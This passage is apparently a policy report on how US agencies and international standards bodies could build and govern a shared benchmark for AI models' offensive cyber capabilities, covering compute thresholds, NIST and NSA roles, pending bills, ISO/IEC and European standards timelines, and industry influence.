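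Computing power is easier to publish as a limit. The draft Great American AI Act uses 10²⁶ operations in training, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model uses for each token) times the number of tokens in the training data:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

This model has 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, so its developer would know before training that it would exceed the US limit. With half as many tokens, it would be well under. De Mooy therefore treats computing power as a way to choose which models to examine, not as a definition of risk. Developers can stay just below a limit, and more efficient methods or extra training at the end can make a model more capable without much more computing power. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview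 had different cyber abilities, but both would probably have fallen on the same side of a limit on total training computation.

An interoperable benchmark could provide a better trigger. The government could publish test conditions and a score, and any developer or laboratory could check whether a model reached that score. The score should be lower than the level that worries the NSA, to allow for differences between laboratories. In the earlier example, results from different laboratories had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so about 95% would fall within 9 points of the average. If the NSA's threshold corresponded to 60% on the public benchmark, a trigger of 50% would catch nearly every model whose average score across laboratories was above 60%. Some weaker models would be reviewed unnecessarily, but this would matter little if reviews were short.

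A developer might still put little effort into testing its own model. The rule could prevent this by counting the highest valid score from any qualified laboratory, not just the developer's.

De Mooy also wants a fixed deadline for reviews. If the review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its reasons. Developers would get a written explanation and a way to appeal, and the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed and how long the reviews took. Publishing these figures would reveal almost nothing about the tests, so it should be the easiest part of the proposal to adopt.

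The deadline is less useful than it seems, because the order gives the government no power to stop a release. The restrictions on Anthropic came from export controls, and those on GPT-5.6 came from a request. A deadline in the framework wouldn't limit either, so Congress would probably have to limit them.

### What the bills in Congress would give NIST

CAISSI exists because the executive branch created it, and a future administration could close it without asking Congress. Three proposals would change that:

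| Proposal | What NIST's centre would get | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year for 2027–2029; authority to evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards for AI security | Discussion draft, published on 4 June 2026 |
| House bill to put the centre into law | $20 million a year for 2027–2032; a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation | Passed the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June 2026 |
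| Future of AI Innovation Act | Authority to develop guidance, standards and performance benchmarks | Reintroduced in the Senate in February 2026 |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Great American AI Act is the broadest proposal. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft is nearly 270 pages long and would create testbeds where public and private laboratories evaluate AI systems together. It would also require large developers to report serious safety incidents. But it would stop states from regulating frontier model development, which is likely to be much more controversial than the parts about NIST. The Congressional Research Service still described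 it as a discussion draft in July.

The House bill is narrower and had advanced further. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, considers the bill's $20 million for the centre insufficient, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would double the centre's current budget, to about a quarter of its British counterpart's. The increase isn't certain, because Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

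The Future of AI Innovation Act is the bill most relevant to a shared benchmark. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the bill would authorise the centre to develop performance benchmarks, and that its testbeds would use the Energy Department's national laboratories. An earlier version passed committee in 2024 but went no further. The bill covers AI in general, so the centre would still have to choose to build a cyber benchmark.

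Neither Roll Call nor FedScoop mentions a provision that would move the decision about covered models from the NSA to NIST. The bills would make NIST's centre more secure and better funded, but they could leave the executive order's division of labour unchanged.

### Three ways to divide the work

The government could limit NIST to writing methods, give NIST and the NSA a benchmark each, or leave the NSA in charge of everything.

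| | Credibility | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST sets methods only | Moderate: outsiders can criticise the method but can't check whether testers followed it | Fast tests, but slow updates to the guidance | High |
| NIST runs an open tier and the NSA a classified one | High, if NIST can publish its results | Slow to set up; the two tests can then run at the same time | High for the NSA's tests; public scores may reveal roughly where the threshold is |
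| The NSA does both | Low outside the government | Fastest | Highest |

If NIST only set methods, it would write the rules on token budgets, repeated attempts, transcript review and uncertainty, and the NSA would apply them to secret tasks. This would cost little and would suit NIST's role as a measurement agency. It could also prevent basic mistakes, such as designating a model after one attempt at each of 40 tasks. But NIST doesn't appear to have finalized the draft guidance on benchmarks that it published in January, and the best models have improved a lot since then. The NSA would sometimes have to test models before NIST had updated the rules.

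In a two-tier system, NIST would publish scores from a benchmark with public rules and tasks that are unclassified but kept secret. The NSA would run its own tests and decide which models are covered. The published scores would be a check on the NSA's classified ones. If model A did much better than model B on NIST's benchmark, but only model B became a covered model, people with security clearances would have a reason to investigate. The difference might have a good explanation, such as an ability that only the NSA's tasks measure.

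The open tier would also be useful for purposes the executive order doesn't cover. NIST could use it to test Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have no reason to volunteer for an NSA review. Companies could use the scores to choose security products, and laboratories in other countries could try to reproduce them.

The main risk to secrecy is that public scores might help a developer estimate the classified threshold. If people learned that a model scoring 55% was not covered and one scoring 62% was, they could guess that the threshold was in between. That would do little harm if the NSA kept its tasks secret, since the developer would still have to pass a test it hadn't seen.

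Leaving everything to the NSA would avoid disputes between agencies and might be the best choice in an emergency, when officials need an answer about one model within days. But it is a poor basis for a shared benchmark, because no outside laboratory could run the tests or reuse the results. The present system is close to this, although CAISI also runs its own evaluations. Very little information is public about either the NSA's testing or CAISI's.

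Two tiers would be the best arrangement, but NIST isn't ready to run its half. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the first phase of NIST's broader evaluation programme doesn't include cyber. CAISI's benchmark with Scale AI doesn't include it either. Building cyber ranges and replacing secret tasks every year would also be a lot of work for a centre that has to cover every national security subject on a small budget.

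Funding alone wouldn't make a tier open, because the centre must also be able to publish results that the White House or a developer dislikes. Congress could require it to publish each score within a fixed time, such as 60 days after the model's public release, and to give a reason whenever it withholds one. Without such a rule, NIST would do better to start with the methods and ask the NSA to state publicly which ones it follows.

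## Getting a benchmark adopted by international standards bodies

Laboratories outside the United States don't have to follow NIST's methods. They would more easily accept an international standard, because their own countries could vote on it and refer to it in laws and contracts. ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organisations, write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. More than 35 national bodies, including those of the US and China, were due to take part in its April 2026 meeting, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

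### From a NIST draft to an ISO/IEC standard

NIST usually starts with a draft guideline and revises it after public comments. AI 800-2, its guidance on running benchmarks, still appears to be a draft after ten months. Even a final guideline wouldn't automatically become an international standard.

NIST's pilot project on "zero drafts", its preliminary texts for standards bodies, began in March 2025. NIST describes the process roughly like this:

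1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones to prioritise.
2. It publishes an outline for each chosen topic and takes comments.
3. It publishes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards development organisation as a proposal.

NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered: how to document AI models and datasets for the public, and AI testing. The full draft on documentation came out in July 2026, 16 months after the project began. The testing draft was still an outline at that point.

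NIST plans to send the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would decide whether to propose the draft as a new project, and SC 42 would decide whether to accept it. After that, according to NIST's *Outline* (2025), NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national delegation, and it doesn't expect to maintain the text.

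An ISO/IEC project then goes through six stages: proposal, preparation, committee, enquiry, approval and publication. A technical specification, which requires less agreement than a full standard, skips the enquiry stage. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026), a list of new projects from ANSI, the US national standards body, includes projects on 24-month and 36-month tracks.

| Step | Who decides | Time |
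|---|---|---|
| NIST guideline | NIST | More than ten months for AI 800-2 |
| Zero draft | NIST | 16 months from the start of the project to the first full draft |
| Proposal to SC 42 | INCITS/AI | Not yet known |
| ISO/IEC project | National bodies in SC 42 | 24 or 36 months, if it keeps to schedule |

If the final revisions and the US committee's decision took six months, going from the start of a zero draft to a published standard would take about four to five years. A benchmark that entered the process now would come out in late 2030 at the earliest.

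Voting accounts for little of this time. The final ballot on SC 42's overview of AI testing ran for eight weeks in 2025, and ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) came out three months later. Drafting can take much longer. SC 42 registered its red-teaming project in April 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. Fourteen months later, it was still in the preparation stage.

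NIST intends the testing draft as a general framework, so it wouldn't contain a benchmark even if every committee approved it. NIST considers the field too fast-moving for a standard on specific technical methods. Its outline does define some useful terms. "Evaluation" covers any systematic judgement of whether something meets a set of criteria, while "testing" means measuring a characteristic with a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Agreed terms would help laboratories that use words such as "red teaming" in different ways.

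The documentation draft may be more useful for a cyber benchmark. NIST's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes standard templates for describing datasets and models. A similar template could provide the common record format that test results need. NIST took comments until 16 September, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) says NIST plans to submit the final draft to a standards body.

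### What the standards bodies have written

By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg's standards body. The table lists those most relevant to a cyber benchmark, along with related work in Europe. The ISO/IEC drafts' status is as of June 2026.

| Document | Status | What it provides |
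|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview of AI testing | Published November 2025 | Methods for applying existing software-testing standards to AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | Approval stage | Methods of analysis, such as simulation |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | Preparation stage | Methods for planning and running red-team tests |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, generative AI that produces text | Preparation stage | Methods for benchmarks, red teaming and interpreting results |
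| ISO/IEC TR 42106, benchmarking AI quality | Publication stage | Background information, with no requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Published 2023 | Management processes |
| EN 18286, quality management under the EU AI Act | Adopted July 2026 | Management processes |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 | Security measures and types of security test |
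| ETSI TS 104 223, baseline security for AI | Published April 2025; later developed into EN 304 223 | Security requirements for organisations |

Judging by their scopes, none of these documents supplies a set of hacking tasks or a way to score a model's ability to attack. The closest is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a Singapore proposal meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Its scope, in ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, covers systems that receive text prompts and produce text. That fits a cyber question set well but may not cover an agent that runs commands on a simulated network.

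NIST could still save time by contributing to this project through the US delegation. It could propose requirements for recording token budgets and repeated attempts, which are useful for almost any test of a language model. If SC 42 then wanted a separate part on agents, it would already have agreed on some of the basics. Singapore's project also shows that NIST isn't the only possible sponsor of a benchmark standard.

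The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write most of the standards that support the EU AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities who think it broke the law have to prove it. The presumption applies only after the European Commission has checked the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standards now in development cover high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, but not the general-purpose models that a cyber benchmark would test.

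CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems, including corrupted training data, misleading inputs and theft of confidential information. It has sections on adversarial testing, red teaming and acceptance criteria. A company could use it to check whether a hospital's AI system resists manipulation, but not whether the underlying model could attack the hospital's network.

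ETSI, a European standards body with members from around the world, used the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as the starting point for its baseline AI security standard. The standard tells organisations to test their AI systems but doesn't provide a benchmark for comparing them.

Europe also wouldn't automatically adopt a benchmark that ISO and IEC had approved. European bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and the Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit. But it decided that ISO/IEC 42001 had different aims from the AI Act and asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286. An international cyber benchmark could have the same problem if its results didn't match the risks that EU law requires developers to assess.

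### Who needs a shared test

In the EU, the demand comes mainly from the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the code, which was published in final form on 10 July 2025. Developers can sign it to show how they meet their legal obligations, though signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The code names four systemic risks that need particular attention (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). One is cyber offence, which includes helping people carry out large, sophisticated attacks. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

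For each risk, developers must describe how harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release. They must also decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) provides an unofficial copy of these commitments.

The code doesn't require developers to use a particular cyber benchmark. If ten developers use ten different tests, the AI Office will get ten reports that it can't easily compare. A shared test would let the office see whether two companies had judged the same level of capability differently.

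The code could encourage adoption without naming a benchmark. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the relevant chapter, says that appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art". If experts came to consider a shared benchmark the best available method, a developer that used a weaker one would have to do more to justify its choice.

Only a few companies would have to agree. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk obligations. An agreement among a dozen companies would therefore cover most of the models that concern the AI Office, long before ISO and IEC could finish a standard.

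In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) considers cybersecurity testing quite mature but finds that safety evaluation lacks common standards. He recommends two tiers of testing. The first would apply to every general-purpose model and consist of a cheap set of general capability tests and some checks for manipulation and loss of control. The second would apply to models that cross a threshold or are meant for high-risk uses, and consist of more expensive tests of specific risks such as cyber offence.

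This would save money, but the first tier could miss a model with average general ability and unusually strong hacking skills. A developer can produce such a model by training it specifically for security work. Adding a few cheap capture-the-flag tasks to the first tier would reduce this risk.

In the United States, federal purchasing creates another kind of demand. The March 2026 agreement between NIST's AI centre and the General Services Administration (GSA) supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the centre will help develop ways to test performance, security and functionality in agencies' everyday work. GSA says the centre will also help choose and interpret benchmarks, and the two agencies will write guidelines and checklists for others to use.

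The platform is large enough for shared tests to save a lot of work. By June 2026, more than 25 agencies were using it, and the GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). If 41 agencies each tested the same ten models, they would run 410 evaluations. With shared results, they could run the ten common evaluations once and test only what was specific to their own work.

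A federal buyer needs to know whether a model can find and fix flaws, and whether an attacker could hijack it. The buyer has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model can take over a corporate network. The GSA agreement could therefore create demand for the defensive half of a cyber benchmark, while the EU code creates demand for the offensive half.

Purchasing requirements could also make a voluntary method hard for suppliers to avoid. If the GSA accepted only results that included the model version, token budget and number of attempts, suppliers would start recording them. The announcements don't contain such a requirement, and writing one into contracts would promote adoption more directly than another guideline.

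### Quicker routes and who controls them

Government evaluators can agree on methods much faster than a formal standards committee. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that the ten-member network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices on 13 February 2026. More detailed advice followed in July, and the whole process took less time than SC 42's red-teaming project had spent in one stage. But the network's advice is voluntary and leaves out tests of agents.

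An industry consortium can also move quickly, and it can build the test as well as describe it. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, reports that two parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples and that it is contributing to the part on generative AI. It could develop a cyber benchmark first and then use that experience to help write the international standard.

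The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have the models, security staff and test results needed to build a demanding benchmark, but the benchmark would be used to judge those same companies. The forum doesn't appear to have published a shared cyber benchmark. If it controlled one, outside evaluators would need to choose the secret tasks and check the scores.

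Cybench and UK AISI's Inspect software have spread without a committee adopting them. The maintainer of such a tool has a lot of power, because changing its default settings can affect laboratories in many countries.

| Route | Who controls it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National standards bodies | Wide recognition | Takes years |
| International network | Evaluators from nine countries and the EU | Fast agreement among laboratories that run tests | Small membership |
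| MLCommons | The consortium and its members | Can build and run a benchmark | Depends on members' money and priorities |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI developers | Access to the best models and expertise | Developers would be judging themselves |
| Widely used tool | Its maintainer | Laboratories can start immediately | The maintainer can change or abandon it |

Specifications developed through these routes can still become formal standards. ISO and IEC's joint technical committee lets approved outside organisations submit finished specifications for a vote, which avoids most of the drafting stages. SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. A benchmark's record format would suit this process well if laboratories had already used it for a year or two and fixed its problems.

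### Can standards keep up with AI?

A 24-month project is slow for this field. UK AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continued, the length would grow about 34-fold in 24 months and about 200-fold in 36, and tasks that were difficult when the committee started would be far too easy by the time it finished.

Europe has tried to solve this by speeding up the committee. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and defer the comments to the next version.

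The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the aim was to have them ready by the end of 2026. The first, EN 18286, took until July 2026, and CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027. Smith, who follows the European process, attributes the delays to the complexity of the work, limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in a very large committee. Skipping a vote saves only a few months, which is about the time AI cyber capabilities take to double.

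A better solution is to standardise the parts that change slowly and keep the tasks out of the standard:

| Part | Contents | Who could maintain it | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | Definitions, required records, statistics, comparisons between laboratories, rules for replacing tasks | ISO and IEC | Every few years |
| Test profile | Token budget, scaffold version, time limit, network access | NIST and other members of the international network | Yearly |
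| Task set | Practice tasks, secret tasks and reserve tasks | The benchmark's operator | Every six months |

Methods can stay useful for a long time. The formulas in ISO 5725, the standard for comparing laboratories, work for AI scores even though the standard is decades older than today's language models. The six-month renewal matches how often Vanschoren recommends updating safety benchmarks.

Specific numbers go out of date sooner. A limit of 5 million tokens would have looked reasonable after the joint exercise on agents. If a standard had set that limit, every laboratory would now be getting comparable scores, but they would be misleadingly low for the best models.

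One drawback of this solution is that two laboratories following the international standard would get comparable scores only if they also used the same profile. The standard should therefore require every result to identify the profile and its version. Countries would also have to agree in advance who could update the profile without another ISO/IEC vote. Otherwise, every change to the token budget would have to go through the same slow process.

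### Would large companies control the standard?

Writing standards takes a lot of staff time, which large companies can spare more easily than universities or charities. An AI developer could use its influence to protect its products, for example by proposing a limit of 10 million tokens and defending it as a reasonable way to save money. Under that limit, every model in UK AISI's study would have failed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated corporate network.

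Faster procedures can make this worse, because a small drafting group gives existing participants more influence. Several members of the European committee warned that the accelerated process could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would see each draft and the public consultation would stay open to everyone.

In ISO and IEC, national bodies vote rather than companies. Each body has one vote and is supposed to represent a range of interests in its country. This limits a company's power, but a multinational can have employees on several national committees. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the European committee has 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade union and consumer groups. These organisations can comment, but comments have much less influence than votes.

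Public money can help more people take part. The EU's StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts who work on technology standards, an average of about €7,800 each. That could pay for travel or a few weeks of work, but not for the years of regular attendance that a large company can fund.

NIST's zero drafts address the problem before a standards committee receives the text. People can send comments by email or hold listening sessions without joining the committee. Their submissions become part of the public record, so journalists and researchers could find out if a developer had asked for a lower token limit. But companies can still send more comments than anyone else, and the committee can change the text after NIST submits it.

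Developers should help with the method because they know a lot about running and securing their models, but independent evaluators should choose the secret tasks and set the token budget. The evaluators could also publish results at several budgets, so that anyone could see whether a dangerous ability appeared only above a proposed limit.

Even without capture, a committee's priorities can keep a benchmark out. In September 2025 the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board postponed new AI projects that weren't directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was temporary, but a proposal for a cyber-capability standard would probably have had to wait, even with wide support.

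### Would rival countries share a cyber test?

The US and China both take part in SC 42, and neither is likely to give the other a set of tasks based on secret knowledge of software flaws. US officials also treat standards as part of the competition between countries. NIST says its AI centre's work in the international network aims to "counter authoritarian influence". NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, a 2026 slide deck, lists combating adversaries' growing influence as one of its goals for standards leadership.

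Europe has similar concerns. CEN and CENELEC want to discuss excluding "high-risk suppliers" from European technical work, according to CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards*. Even close allies may not share everything. The White House, for example, asked developers to let US authorities test new models before the UK institute did.

But countries can use the same method without sharing their tasks. Suppose two groups of countries each have a secret task set, and both follow the same specification. They test an older open-weight model and a new one:

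| | Older model | New model | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's tasks | 40% | 60% | 2.25 times |
| Group B's tasks | 30% | 50% | 2.33 times |

Group B's tasks are harder, so its percentages are lower. But both groups find that the new model's odds of success are a little more than twice the older model's. They can compare this result without revealing any tasks. Their agreement would be good evidence of progress if each group had used enough tasks to keep the uncertainty small and both sets measured similar skills.

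The groups would still have to trust each other's reports. A government could exaggerate a foreign model's abilities to justify restrictions, or understate those of a model made in its own country. The other group could check results for open-weight models by repeating the test with its own tasks, but not for models that only the developer and its government could use. Results on those models would probably remain useful mainly among allies.
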